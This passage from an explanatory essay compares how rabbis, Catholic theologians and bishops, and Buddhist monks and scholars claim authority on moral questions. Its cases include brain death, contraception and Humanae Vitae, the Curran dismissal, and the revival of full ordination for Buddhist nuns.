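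The committee also drew on new medical arguments. In 2008 the US President's Council on Bioethics had acknowledged that some brain-dead bodies on ventilators can heal wounds or sustain a pregnancy, though most of its members still defended brain death as a standard for death. That finding weakens the claim that the body has stopped functioning as a whole, but it does much less to weaken a rabbi's view that death is the permanent loss of breathing. The Forward's *Case for Organ Donation Remains Solid* accused the study of misconstruing both the medicine and the law.

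According to The Forward's *Orthodox Rabbinic Group Seeks To Clarify Stance on Organ Donation*, people understood the study to cast doubt on donating vital organs while upholding a Jew's right to receive them. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a recipient does not decide when surgeons remove the donor's heart. But a community that accepted hearts and refused to donate them would look bad, and JTA reported that some rabbis feared hospitals would refuse transplants to Orthodox patients. These consequences were a reason to consider the ruling carefully, but they don't affect whether the donor is dead.

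In January 2011 the Rabbinical Council of America said it took no official position on brain-stem death. It named respected authorities on both sides and left each rabbi to decide after study and consultation. Nearly a hundred rabbis then signed a petition reaffirming their acceptance of brain-stem death, while granting that the opposing view was also legitimate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Acceptance of brain-stem death reaffirmed by rabbis*. A hospital that wants to follow Jewish law in treating a patient on a ventilator therefore needs to find out which rabbi the patient followed.

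### Newman's woodchopper

Louis Newman, a scholar of Jewish ethics, doubted that old texts could settle such cases at all. His essay "Woodchoppers and Respirators" (1990) takes its title from a rule in Isserles's additions to Caro's code. The rule lets people stop someone from chopping wood outside if the noise prevents a dying person's soul from departing, because this only removes an obstacle. Modern rabbis have asked whether switching off a dying patient's respirator is the same kind of act.

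A respirator resembles the noise in that it delays death from outside, but it also resembles food or medicine in that it supplies something the patient needs to live. Isserles could not have said which resemblance matters. Newman argued that modern interpreters decide this using assumptions about death and treatment that the text does not contain, and that they ought to state and defend those assumptions. The same applies to the collapsed building, since a rescuer searching for breath is not much like a neurologist testing a patient on a respirator.

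Newman wanted Jewish ethicists to keep reading Jewish texts. In a passage that Washofsky quotes, he said that their work is Jewish because it tries to "carry forward the views contained within that long textual tradition". But he objected to presenting their conclusions as though they came from the texts alone.

Mark Washofsky's *The Woodchopper Revisited* supplies much of what a posek, or decisor, could say in reply. Washofsky, a Reform rabbi and professor, agrees that legal texts seldom have a single determinate meaning, but this is true of all legal argument by analogy. A judge who applies an old case about carriages to a car also has to decide which similarities count. Washofsky finds that several rabbis who used the woodchopper passage made their assumptions plain enough for readers to assess. A posek might add that he rarely relies on one passage, and that his followers come to him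 because they trust his judgement when the texts don't settle a question.

That is a good defence of the posek's right to rule, but a weaker one of the sentence "Judaism permits switching off the respirator", which leaves out the posek's judgement. An outsider should ask which analogy he used and how he would answer a colleague who preferred a different one.

### Scholars who also rule

Daniel Sperber, an Orthodox rabbi and a professor of Talmud at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, used both kinds of training to address whether women may read from the Torah in synagogue. In Book's translation, in *Can a woman read from the Torah in public?*, the Talmud says that anyone may be among the seven readers on the Sabbath, "even a minor and even a woman". It then says that a woman should not read "on account of *kevod ha-tsibur*", the dignity of the congregation.

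One explanation of "the dignity of the congregation" is that a woman's reading from the Torah might suggest that none of the men could. If that is the reason, it seems weak in a congregation where everyone went to school. *Public Dignity or Human Dignity?*, in The Times of Israel, summarises the argument of Sperber's *Congregational Dignity and Human Dignity* (2002) that women's distress at being excluded is a matter of human dignity, which halakhah also protects and which outweighs the congregation's dignity.

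Historical scholarship helps with the first half of this argument, about what the ancient rabbis feared, but scholars have disputed that too. Henkin (2001), in *Qeri'at Ha-Torah by Women*, argued from a parallel early text, the Tosefta, that a woman may not read the Torah publicly if even one man present is able to. Others deny that the congregation's dignity concerned social status, because a man of the lowest status in Jewish law may read. They think the relevant difference is that men have a duty to hear the Torah and women do not.

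The second half, that present-day distress should override the older concern, is a decision about the law. Sperber has the standing to propose it because he is an ordained rabbi, and his chair at Bar-Ilan gives him no special authority over it. Aryeh Frimer, who has written at length on women's prayer services, began his *Review of Daniel Sperber's Darka shel Halakha* by professing the greatest respect for Sperber as a scholar, but that respect did not oblige him to accept the ruling. Only a few Orthodox congregations have adopted the practice.

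Human dignity was also central to a dispute in the Conservative movement, which treats halakhah as binding but allows historical scholarship more influence on it. On 6 December 2006 the movement's 25-member law committee voted on opinions about homosexuality. In *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah*, Dorff, Nevins and Reisner (2006) kept the biblical ban on intercourse between men but lifted the other prohibitions, which they attributed to later rabbis. Their opinion passed by thirteen votes to twelve and made it possible to ordain gay rabbis and hold same-sex ceremonies. Roth (2006) upheld the traditional bans, and his opinion also received thirteen votes, with eight against and four abstentions. One rabbi, Adam Kligfeld, voted for both.

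A third opinion, *Same-Sex Attraction and Halakhah* (Levy, 2006), passed with only six votes in favour. Levy also kept the bans, but he disputed what had become the common view of homosexuality. Dorff and colleagues had relied on that view, writing in *Summary of "Homosexuality, Human Dignity and Halakha"* (2006) that modern psychology had shown that some people cannot simply become heterosexual. That part of the disagreement was factual, and psychologists were better placed than either side to resolve it. Roth and Dorff disagreed mainly about law, particularly how far human dignity can override a prohibition. Both were rabbis and professors, so neither could dismiss the other as an amateur.

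Roth, Levy and two other members resigned from the committee in protest, according to The Forward's *Conservative Panel Votes To Permit Gay Rabbis*. A committee member wrote in Jewish Journal's *Law Committee's gay ruling stepped outside Halacha* (2006) that homosexuality had merely exposed deeper divisions in the movement. The committee's papers, such as Sharzer's *Organ Donation After Cardiac Death* (2010), open with a notice that the committee provides guidance and the individual rabbi is the authority. In 2007, one Conservative rabbi could therefore refuse to bless two men's union while another agreed to, and both could cite the committee.

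## Catholic theologians, bishops and universities

Unlike Judaism, the Catholic Church has a single teaching office, the *magisterium*, which the pope and the bishops exercise. Some Catholic theologians know far more about moral theology than the average bishop, but their learning gives them no power to bind anyone. Several lost their posts in the twentieth century after publicly disagreeing with Rome.

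### Grades of teaching

Popes and bishops teach with different degrees of authority, and each degree calls for a different response from Catholics. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, sets out the grades. Catholics must believe, as part of their faith, whatever the magisterium (the Church's teaching authority) infallibly declares that God has revealed, such as the divinity of Christ. The magisterium may also teach something "in a definitive way" because it is closely connected with revelation, and Catholics must then firmly accept it. Other teaching on faith and morals calls for "religious submission of will and intellect", which means more than keeping quiet about disagreement. Most teaching in encyclicals, including the 2026 encyclical on AI, calls for this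 last response.

The Congregation also conceded that bishops sometimes have to judge practical questions on uncertain information, and that some of their documents on such questions have had flaws.

Catholics may not simply disregard teachings that are not infallible, though outsiders often think they may. A pope can still revise some of what he has taught. It can be hard to tell which grade a teaching belongs to, because bishops around the world can teach infallibly without meeting, if they agree that Catholics must hold a position as definitive. Nobody announces when this has happened, so theologians have to work it out from the kind of document, its wording and how often the magisterium has repeated the teaching, and a good theologian may do this better than a bishop.

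However, a theologian also needs a *canonical mission* to teach in the Church's name. Church authorities give this mission and can withdraw it, though withdrawing it does not reduce the theologian's expertise.

### The commission on birth control

In 1930 Pius XI condemned contraception in the encyclical *Casti Connubii*. Pius XII later let couples with good reasons confine sex to the wife's infertile days. *The Impact of Humanae Vitae* recounts that John XXIII set up a confidential commission on overpopulation in 1963, shortly before he died. It had six members, three of them laymen. His successor, Paul VI, enlarged it several times as its subject widened to the Church's whole view of sex in marriage. By March 1966 it had about 75 members, including doctors, demographers, theologians and sixteen cardinals and bishops. Patrick and Patty Crowley, a married couple from the Chicago area, brought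 letters from Catholics who had tried to rely on infertile days and found it a strain.

Most of the lay members did not want change when they arrived. John Cavanagh, a psychiatrist on the commission, told the American philosopher Germain Grisez that they were surprised to hear theologians argue for it at a session in March 1965. Grisez recorded this in notes that Catholic Bridge reproduces. He opposed any change and may have exaggerated the theologians' influence.

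Six priests wrote the commission's final report, which thirteen other theologians and several other experts also signed. In Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues (1966), *Pontifical Commission on Birth Control*, they argued that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but that each sexual act need not be. On this view, a couple who were bringing up four children and used a contraceptive to avoid a fifth would not be rejecting parenthood. They added that the Church had already accepted the main point by allowing couples to use infertile days, which let them deliberately separate sex from its reproductive effect. They thought the moral difference lay between selfish and generous motives, and that artificial means were not wrong in themselves. They still ruled out abortion and, in general, sterilisation.

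The authors also had to explain why the Church had condemned contraception for so long. They answered that earlier teachers had been defending procreation against sects such as the Gnostics and the Cathars, who thought it evil. They said the Church still held that value but would now apply it differently in light of new knowledge. This is the weakest part of the report, because a Catholic who had learned in 1930 that every contraceptive act was gravely sinful would have called the proposal a reversal.

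Four theologians on the other side put their case in a paper of their own. The Papal Commission's minority report reduces the debate to whether contraception is "always seriously evil". They said that it was, and that the Church could not change its answer. Christianity Today's *Catholic Dilemma* quotes their main reason. If the Church admitted that contraception was not intrinsically evil, it would also have to admit that the Holy Spirit had assisted the Protestant churches, while popes had gone along with a serious error for half a century. (Anglican bishops had cautiously accepted contraception in 1930, a few months before Pius XI condemned it.)

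This argument does not show what is wrong with contraception, but it could persuade a Catholic who believed that the Spirit protects popes from errors of that size. According to *The Documents of the Papal Commission on Birth Control*, a third paper tried to show that the Church could change its teaching but did not discuss whether contraception was right or wrong. The commission was therefore arguing about both a moral norm and the limits of papal authority, and its doctors and demographers had no special expertise in either.

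Somebody leaked the papers in 1967, and the press has called them the majority and minority reports ever since. Grisez complained that the leakers chose these labels to mislead, because the "majority report" was the commission's final report and the "minority report" only summarised one side's theology. He had a point, though most members did favour change. National Catholic Register's *Humanae Vitae*, which defends the pope, reports that nine of the fifteen prelates present and twelve of the nineteen theologians voted in favour. Catholics for Choice's *Humanae Vitae*, whose publisher campaigns against the ban, gives nine of twelve bishops and fifteen of nineteen theologians. The bishops' figures agree if three of the fifteen abstained, but the theologians' figures conflict.

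### Paul VI's answer and the American dissent

Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, the head of the Congregation, wanted a reply to the commission's report (National Catholic Reporter, *New birth control commission papers reveal Vatican's hand*). Grisez and John Ford, a Jesuit member of the commission, helped him prepare one.

Paul VI (1968) upheld the ban in *Humanae Vitae*. He thanked the commission but said that its conclusions did not excuse him from examining the question himself, especially as its members had not fully agreed. He also objected that some had used criteria that conflicted with earlier teaching. He argued that sex both unites a couple and can produce children, and that nobody may deliberately separate the two in any sexual act. He said that couples who used infertile days were taking advantage of a natural cycle, whereas contraception obstructed one. The final report had already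 rejected this distinction on the grounds that couples using either method want the same result.

Time's *The Pope and Birth Control* quotes the pope's principle that nobody may do evil so that good may follow. The commission's majority could have accepted this principle, because they denied that contraception was evil.

It would be fairer to say that Paul VI overruled his commission than that he "completely ignored" it, as Catholics for Choice writes. The encyclical gives his reasons. He had asked the commission for evidence and advice, and a vote of twelve theologians to seven, or fifteen to four, could not oblige him to follow the majority.

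On 30 July 1968, the day after the Vatican published Paul VI's encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, eighty-seven American theologians said publicly that they did not accept its ban on all artificial contraception. Their spokesman was Charles Curran, a priest who taught moral theology at the Catholic University of America in Washington. The year before, the university's trustees, most of whom were bishops, had refused to reappoint him. *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1989), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors, recounts how the faculty then voted 400 to 18 to stop teaching. The students joined them, and after five days the trustees gave in and promoted him.

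More than 600 Catholic academics eventually endorsed the 1968 statement. A university board of inquiry questioned 38 witnesses and found it a responsible dissent. That November the American bishops wrote in a letter that theologians might dissent only for serious reasons, without challenging the Church's authority to teach and without giving scandal. Curran relied on this letter for the rest of his career at the university. He and his defenders sometimes said it recognised a right to dissent, though the word "only" makes it sound more like a warning. The bishops had not joined the dissenters, and they urged Catholics who had used contraceptives not to lose heart but to go to confession, according to the text preserved in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1968).

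### Curran's removal

The Congregation wrote to Curran in July 1979, enclosing sixteen pages of objections to his books. He had argued that the Church should change its teaching on divorce, that contraception did not even violate an ideal, and that homosexual acts might not be wrong in some cases. He said he disagreed only with teachings that were not infallible, and only about specific, complicated actions.

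Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, signed the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to Father Charles Curran* (1986), which stated that Catholics owe religious submission even to teaching that popes and bishops have not made definitive. Ratzinger concluded that someone who refused this submission, as Curran had, was "not suitable nor eligible to teach Catholic theology". Curran had offered not to teach sexual ethics, which he had not taught for over a decade. Ratzinger rejected the offer, arguing that Catholic theology could not be divided in this way.

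Ratzinger also wrote that the Council of Trent, in the sixteenth century, had defined that nobody can dissolve a consummated marriage between Christians. Historians have questioned this claim. Venice ruled Greek Christians who allowed remarriage after adultery, and its envoys persuaded the council to soften its wording. The council condemned people who said that the Church was wrong to forbid the practice, but did not condemn the Greeks directly. The historians' objection could have helped Curran on divorce, but not on contraception, where Ratzinger did not rely on any council's definition.

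The university's chancellor, Cardinal James Hickey, suspended Curran from teaching theology in January 1987. A faculty committee agreed that the trustees could withdraw his canonical mission, provided he kept teaching moral theology or ethics somewhere in the university. The trustees withdrew it in April 1988. They offered him ethics courses in the sociology department, but wanted him to accept that he would not be teaching Catholic theology, and he refused.

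Curran had meanwhile sued the university for breach of contract. Judge Frederick Weisberg ruled against him in February 1989. He found that the university was committed both to academic freedom and to the Holy See, and that it had never promised in Curran's contract that academic freedom would always take precedence.

The professors' association concluded that the trustees had violated Curran's academic freedom and, in effect, taken away his tenure. Its investigators argued that Ratzinger had objected only to Curran's teaching in the Church's name, which Curran could no longer do once he had lost his canonical mission. The university's lawyers answered that, by Curran's own testimony, Ratzinger's judgment applied in any department. The lawyers seem to be right about what Ratzinger meant, because he called Curran unfit to teach Catholic theology and named no department where he might teach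 it. The investigators had a better point about the university's promises, because the university had told its accreditor that it followed the association's standards on tenure.

The lawyers also wrote that Church teachings are data for Catholic theology, and that theologians may not ignore them any more than physicists may ignore laboratory data. The comparison would fit a theologian who misreported *Humanae Vitae*, but Curran reported it accurately and said that it was mistaken. Physicists may also publish their doubts about a measurement, and those doubts are sometimes correct.

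*Charles Curran Case*, a 1986 editorial in the Jesuit magazine America, noted that many moral theologians considered Curran's views mainstream. The board of the Catholic Theological Society of America said that a majority of well-known moral theologians shared them. Crisis Magazine's *The Curran Controversy* took Rome's side but did not dispute his competence. It called the case one of "truth in packaging" because the question was whether he could accurately be called a Catholic theologian. His students needed to know both what the Church taught and what most moral theologians thought of it. Curran could have addressed the concern about packaging by labelling each clearly, but bishops feared that students would then prefer the theologians' view.

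In 1979 Rome withdrew the canonical mission of Hans Küng, a Swiss priest who had questioned papal infallibility. The University of Tübingen, a German state university, moved him out of its Catholic faculty but let him keep teaching. Curran found a permanent post in 1991 at Southern Methodist University, a Protestant institution in Texas.

### *Donum Veritatis* and the mandatum

The Congregation published *Donum Veritatis*, also signed by Ratzinger, four years after its judgment on Curran. It told theologians who could not accept a non-definitive teaching to study it again and consider their colleagues' objections. A theologian who still had difficulties should take them to Church authorities, not to the mass media. If he remained unconvinced, he might have to suffer "in silence and prayer". The Congregation reserved the word "dissent" for public opposition and recognised no right to it. It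 also said that a theologian could not justify disagreement merely by finding the opposite view more probable, or by appealing to his conscience.

These rules are stricter than the American bishops' norms of 1968, which assumed that some theologians would dissent openly. For six years Curran had asked the Congregation whether it accepted those norms.

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith based its case on the rights of ordinary Catholics. Most of them cannot assess a dispute between a professor and a pope, but they are entitled to hear what their church teaches. If enough theologians dissent, their shared opinion becomes a "parallel magisterium" that people live by. This worry is reasonable when a priest tells his parish that contraception is no longer a sin without mentioning that the pope disagrees. It is a weaker reason to keep a theologian from publishing in an academic journal,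 where readers know he is making an argument.

The theologians argue that bishops need critics, because the magisterium can discover a mistake only if somebody is free to describe it. The Congregation partly agreed, saying that a theologian's objections could lead to real progress, but it wanted him to make them privately. *Donum Veritatis, the Roman Instruction on the Ecclesial Vocation of the Theologian*, a hostile commentary, presents this requirement as part of a long papal effort to control theology. If theologians who disagree keep quiet, what the rest publish also gives outsiders poor evidence of what theologians as a group believe.

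The same year, John Paul II issued *Ex corde Ecclesiae*, his constitution for Catholic higher education. He repeated a rule from the 1983 Code of Canon Law that Catholics who teach theology in such institutions need a *mandatum* from a competent Church authority, normally the local bishop. In 1987 Hickey had threatened to use this rule against Curran, who knew of no American bishop who had invoked it before. The American norms, which came into force in 2001, describe the mandatum as the bishop's acknowledgement that a professor teaches in communion with the Church. The professor still teaches in his own name, not in the Church's as he would under a canonical mission.

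A bishop can grant a theologian the acknowledgement called a mandatum, but he can also refuse it. Richard McBrien, a priest who taught theology at Notre Dame, announced in 2000 that he would not apply for one because he thought no outside authority should vet a university's teachers. The mandatum was also of limited use as a label, because bishops did not have to publish the names of those who had one, and a student might have to ask her professor whether he did.

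### Margaret Farley's *Just Love*

Margaret Farley, a nun of the Sisters of Mercy, taught Christian ethics at Yale Divinity School, where no bishop could remove her from her post. In *Just Love* (2006), she judged sexual relationships by whether they were just, and concluded that some same-sex relationships and some remarriages after divorce could be. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith published a notification against the book in June 2012. The Congregation said that her views on these matters contradicted or did not conform to Church teaching (Filteau 2012, *Vatican criticizes US theologian's book on sexual ethics*). It also complained that when she mentioned the magisterium at all, she treated it as "one opinion among others" (quoted in Catholic World Report).

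According to the American bishops' announcement, USCCB's *Vatican Critiques Book By Mercy Sister Margaret Farley* (2012), the notification bars anyone from using the book as a valid expression of Catholic teaching in counselling or in dialogue with other religions. A rabbi who read it to learn what the Catholic Church teaches about remarriage would get the wrong answer.

In *Statement by Mercy Sister Margaret A. Farley*, Farley did not dispute that some of her positions departed from official teaching, and said she had never meant the book to express that teaching. A former student and colleague wrote in *Just Love, Margaret Farley, and the Vatican*, published by Feminist Studies in Religion, that Farley had not been writing a Roman Catholic sexual ethic.

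Rome and Farley therefore agreed that the book was not official Catholic teaching, which is what an outsider would most want to know. They disagreed about whether her conclusions were right and whether a nun who taught theology should have published them. She regretted that the notification reported her conclusions without considering her arguments. Her complaint is reasonable if the Congregation wanted to persuade readers that she was mistaken, but it could warn them that the book was not official teaching without answering her arguments. Farley also claimed that her views were deeply coherent with the central aims of the Christian moral tradition. This is an interpretation of the tradition, and the Congregation rejected it. An outsider can report both positions if he says who holds each.

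### Universities that distrust theology

Theologians at secular universities also face pressure from secular colleagues. University College London opened in the 1820s without teaching theology, partly because its founders wanted to admit students of every faith and none. John Henry Newman, an English convert to Catholicism who later became a cardinal, replied in lectures in Dublin in 1852 that a university that claims to teach all knowledge cannot leave out knowledge of God. But a secular colleague would first ask whether theologians have any knowledge of God.

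Sceptics' best evidence came from the Congregation itself, which wrote in *Donum Veritatis* that revelation, as the magisterium interprets it, gives theology its principles, and that anyone who removed them would no longer be doing theology. Unlike a historian, who may follow the evidence to any conclusion, a Catholic theologian knows some of his conclusions in advance. A hiring committee could reasonably ask whether he would be free to publish research that contradicted them. Critics such as McCutcheon would go further and treat theologians' claims as something to study.

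A professor can test much of a theologian's work without sharing its principles. An atheist, for example, can judge whether *Humanae Vitae* is consistent in banning contraception but allowing couples to use infertile days. But a university that excluded everyone trained in Catholic theology would lose people who can judge how much authority a Church document carries. Its remaining experts might tell a journalist that *Humanae Vitae* is infallible because a pope wrote it. The encyclical contains no claim to infallibility, though Ford and Grisez argued in 1978 that the world's bishops had already taught the ban on contraception infallibly.

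### Noonan's history of changed teaching

John Noonan, an American legal historian who later became a federal judge, advised the birth control commission on the history of the Church's teaching. His book *Contraception* (1965) traces how theologians defended the ban from the ancient world onwards. Their reasons changed a good deal, and some depended on mistaken biology. The commission's final report makes a similar point about obsolete knowledge. But Noonan also found that no Catholic theologian had ever taught that contraception was a good act, which helped the four theologians who wanted to keep the ban.

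In *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), John T. Noonan examined changes in other moral rules. Medieval councils condemned lending at interest, but by the 1830s the Vatican was telling confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate. In 1866 the Vatican stated that slavery was not in itself contrary to natural or divine law, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council listed it among offences against human dignity.

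Cardinal Avery Dulles, a Jesuit theologian, replied that Noonan had mistaken developments for reversals, and that the Church had never infallibly taught what it later gave up. He may be right about infallibility, but his reply is less convincing about slavery, because a priest would have told a slave owner very different things in 1866 and a century later. Noonan's history shows that Catholics cannot defend the ban on contraception by claiming that the Church's moral teaching never changes, though it does not show that the Church ought to lift it.

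Noonan's work helps to check summaries like one in *Donum Veritatis*, where the Congregation wrote that the Church "has always held" that nobody should be forced to embrace the faith. Theologians did generally teach that about people who had never been Christians. But Thomas Aquinas, the most influential of them, held that rulers could compel heretics to keep the faith they had already accepted, and he thought that the stubborn ones deserved death. The Congregation's statement is accurate about conversion, but it leaves out that the Church approved for centuries of punishing people who left.

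## Monks, meditation teachers and professors on Buddhist ethics

Buddhists have no equivalent of the Catholic magisterium. The Dalai Lama, whom outsiders sometimes treat as a Buddhist pope, has repeatedly said that he cannot change monastic law by himself. Someone who asks what Buddhism teaches about conduct may hear from a monk, a meditation teacher or a professor.

Monks and nuns base their authority on their ordination, which Buddhists trace through a line of earlier monastics to the Buddha, and on years of living under the Vinaya, the monastic code. Meditation teachers, often laypeople, rely on long practice and on their own teachers' permission to teach. Professors rely on languages, manuscripts and history, as Schopen did when he used inscriptions to show that Indian monks had money to give away.

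Monks, meditation teachers and professors can give very different answers about Buddhist ethics. Buddhist laypeople undertake to avoid "sexual misconduct", and a fellow student on a meditation course once asked Amod Lele what that covers. The course's lay teacher, S. N. Goenka, gave only rape and adultery as examples. Lele (2009) notes that premodern Buddhists usually forbade much more.

### Full ordination for women

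For most of the past thousand years, women in Sri Lanka, Thailand and Tibet could live by religious precepts but could not become fully ordained nuns (*bhikkhunis* in Pali, *bhikshunis* in Sanskrit). The obstacle comes from the Vinaya's account of how the order of nuns began, which Anālayo (2013) examines in *The Legality of Bhikkhunī Ordination*. Mahāpajāpatī, the Buddha's foster mother, became the first nun by accepting eight principles. The sixth requires a woman to train for two years as a probationer and then seek ordination from the communities of both monks and nuns. New nuns therefore cannot be ordained without existing nuns. In Sri Lanka the order of nuns seems to have died out in the eleventh century, and the Indian master who introduced monks' ordination to Tibet in the eighth century brought no nuns with him.

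East Asian Buddhists still have an order of nuns, whose lineage Sri Lankan nuns brought to China in the fifth century. But since about the eighth century Chinese monastics have followed a different version of the Vinaya from the one used in Theravada countries such as Sri Lanka and Thailand. Strict Theravada monks regard Chinese nuns as a separate community whose legal acts they cannot recognise. Many Tibetan monks, who follow a third version, raise a similar objection. Bhikkhu Bodhi's *The revival of bhikkhunī ordination in the Theravāda tradition* (2007) says that the legalists object mainly because they think reviving the Theravada order of nuns is legally impossible, though some may also be biased against women.

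In July 2007 the University of Hamburg hosted a congress on the ordination of Buddhist nuns, with 65 speakers and nearly 400 participants. Heisig (2008) thought it a landmark that pure philologists had helped with a question of Buddhist practice. The Berzin Archives' *Bhikshuni vinaya and ordination lineages* (2007) records the two main proposals for Tibetan women. Tibetan monks could ordain the first nuns without other nuns taking part, as Korean monks had done after the Second World War, or jointly with nuns of the Chinese lineage. Most of the panel would have accepted either proposal. Wu Yin, a nun from Taiwan, said any decision would be acceptable except one to do more research.

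Samdhong Rinpoche, a senior Tibetan monk, answered that the Indian commentaries Tibetans follow did not permit monks alone to ordain nuns, and that many monks opposed mixing two versions of the Vinaya in one ceremony. He called the question purely one of Vinaya, not gender.

The Dalai Lama wanted women to be able to receive full ordination in the Tibetan tradition, and the International Congress on Buddhist Women announced his support in the title of its press release, *Dalai Lama Announces “Full Support” for Introduction of Full Ordination for Women* (2007). He declined, however, to decide the matter himself, saying "I am not a Buddha." He could have ritual texts translated for Tibetan women who had already taken the Chinese ordination, but a Tibetan ordination needed a consensus of senior monks, and some of them strongly resisted it.

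The Dalai Lama deferred to tradition much less on astronomy than on the Vinaya, the monastic code. He rejected the traditional teaching that the earth is flat, and recalled using his telescope to show his tutors in Lhasa the shadows of the moon's mountains. They had to agree that the moon did not give off its own light. Accepting this did not require a vote by a monastic council. He thought the Vinaya was different because only an omniscient Buddha could know which actions to require and which to forbid. The monks would therefore still have to agree to act on a passage even after a philologist had told him what it meant.

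Anālayo, a monk who is also a scholar at Hamburg, worked out the legal case for ordaining Theravada women. He asked what the Pali Vinaya permits, whether or not the events in it happened. In its account, after Mahāpajāpatī accepted the eight principles, she asked the Buddha what to do about the women who had followed her, and he told the monks to ordain them. When later candidates were ashamed to answer monks' questions about their genitals and menstruation, the Buddha had the nuns question and ordain them first, and the monks ordain them afterwards.

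Anālayo argues that the first ruling applies when no order of nuns exists and the second when one does. The Buddha never abolished the ordination of nuns by monks alone, though he explicitly ended two other practices. He abolished an early form of ordination for monks when he replaced it, and he told monks to stop hearing nuns' confessions once the nuns could do it themselves.

Anālayo applied this to a 1998 ceremony at Bodh Gaya, India, where Chinese nuns took part in ordaining women from Sri Lanka and Theravada monks then ordained the women again. He reasoned that if the Chinese nuns were unqualified, no existing order of nuns could ordain Theravada women, so the ordination by monks alone was valid. The women had not formally been probationers, but under the Vinaya this is a fault of the nuns who ordain them and does not invalidate the ordination.

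Ṭhānissaro, an American monk who wrote a standard handbook on the monastic code, rejects the ordination of nuns by monks alone. In *On Ordaining Bhikkhunīs Unilaterally* (2015), he argues that a later version of a Vinaya rule cancels the earlier one unless the Buddha indicated otherwise. The Buddha did so when he let five monks instead of ten ordain a man in outlying districts, because he defined "outlying district". He did so again when he let a woman threatened by rogues on the road send a messenger to her second ordination, because he said that monks could "also" ordain through a messenger. The rule that both nuns and monks must ordain a woman has no such qualification, so on Ṭhānissaro's reading it cancels the earlier rule that let monks do it alone.

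Both monks base their arguments on something the Buddha did not say. Anālayo expects an explicit cancellation and Ṭhānissaro an explicit exception, and each has found examples in the Vinaya. Better knowledge of Pali would probably not settle which omission matters more.

Ṭhānissaro also accuses Anālayo of inconsistency. As a historian, Anālayo has argued that the eight principles probably came later than Mahāpajāpatī's ordination, yet his legal argument works only if they came first. Anālayo can hold both positions, just as a judge can apply a statute while doubting the story in its preamble. But the history may well trouble a monk who keeps the rules because he believes the Buddha laid them down as described.

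His other, practical objection is that a new nun learns by living with experienced nuns, and monks may not live with nuns, so the first generation would have to learn from books or from each other. This would be a problem even if Anālayo were right about the law. The women of 1998 had kept ten precepts for many years, which helps but is not the same as training under a senior nun. The two monks have kept arguing, and Anālayo (2025) restated the legal case for general readers.

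### Perth and Bhutan

Ajahn Brahm, the British-born abbot of Bodhinyana Monastery near Perth, Australia, did not wait for agreement before hosting the full ordination of four nuns on 22 October 2009. They were the first in the Thai Forest Tradition, according to Lion's Roar's *Why was Ajahn Brahm expelled from the Wat Pa Phong Sangha?* (2009). Eight Theravada nuns ordained them first, as the double ordination procedure requires (*A Garland for the Bhikkhunis of Perth*). On 1 November the monks of Wat Pah Pong, the Thai monastery that headed his network, met and expelled him.

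A monastery in the network explained the decision three days later in Forest Sangha's *Report from Wat Nanachat regarding Wat Pah Pong decision* (2009). For most of the senior monks, the argument about whether the ordination was valid "is not the point". They objected that Ajahn Brahm had broken his commitments to the Thai monastic authorities, who did not recognise such ordinations, and that he had hidden his plans until a week beforehand, although a meeting of abbots was due to discuss the question in December. In another account, published by Lion's Roar, they expelled him chiefly because he would not call the ordination invalid or treat the women as junior to novice monks. Both accounts could be true, since monks angry about the secrecy might still have kept him if he had backed down.

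Chandako (2009), in *Letter Ajahn Chandako on the Bhikkhuni Ordination in Perth 2009*, denied that the opponents were sexist and pointed out that two of them had spent years improving women's monastic training. That is some evidence about their motives, but none about the Vinaya. The expulsion settled who belonged to the network, not whether the four women were nuns.

At the king's request, Bhutan's chief monk, the Je Khenpo, ordained a group of women over three days in June 2022. Finnegan and Roloff (2022), in *Women Receive Full Ordination in Bhutan For First Time in Modern History*, put the number at 144, while BBS's *HH Je Khenpo completes conferring Gelongma vows to nuns* (2022) puts it at 142. The University of Virginia describes the ordination as restoring the nuns' lineage of the Vinaya that Tibetans follow, but adds that by most accounts the lineage had never reached Tibet or Bhutan.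 More than 261 nuns from 14 countries took part in a second ordination in November 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Bhutan begins second historic Bhikkhuni Ordination, over 260 nuns take part*.

Tricycle's *Bhikshuni Lineage Restored in Bhutan* reports that opponents still want women to wait for Maitreya, the next Buddha, to ordain them. Tenzin Palmo, a prominent nun in the Tibetan tradition, replies that the Buddha allowed monks to ordain nuns when no nuns were available. She also suspects that Tibetan monks fear losing power and status (Religion Watch's *Tibetan Buddhist women’s ordination*). The Je Khenpo heads Bhutan's monks and is an expert on the Vinaya, so his decision to ordain nuns carries great weight there, but it does not oblige Tibetan abbots in India to do the same.

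### The Dalai Lama and José Cabezón on sexual misconduct

On 10 June 1997 a reporter asked the Dalai Lama about the morality of homosexual behaviour. He answered that from a Buddhist point of view, sex between men or between women "is generally considered sexual misconduct", though from society's point of view it could be harmless and enjoyable. The next day in San Francisco he met seven gay and lesbian leaders. One of them, Steve Peskind, had requested the meeting and describes it in *According to Buddhist Tradition*, published in Lion's Roar.

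José Cabezón, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was also there. In his lecture *Thinking through Texts*, Cabezón (2008) recalls that the Dalai Lama first condemned discrimination and then turned to a passage by Tsongkhapa, the Tibetan monk whose followers founded the Dalai Lama's school. According to Tsongkhapa, a man commits misconduct if he has sex with another man, masturbates, has oral or anal sex even with his wife, or has sex in daylight. Tsongkhapa does allow him to hire a prostitute and to have up to five orgasms a night.

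The Dalai Lama suggested that some of this might need rethinking for a different time and society, but said that no single teacher could redefine the precepts. He asked for more research and discussion among the Buddhist traditions. He was describing what the precept requires of Buddhists and did not want governments to enforce it. His 2014 comment that gay marriage is "individual business", reported in South China Morning Post's *Dalai Lama says he has no problem with gay marriage*, was therefore consistent with his view of the precept.

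His answer to the reporter does not match the passage he relied on in one respect. Cabezón found that Tsongkhapa does not prohibit sex between women. But Cabezón overstates this when he says that the monks who wrote these rules allowed lesbians "complete sexual freedom", because by his own account they were addressing only men and never considered what would count as misconduct for a woman.

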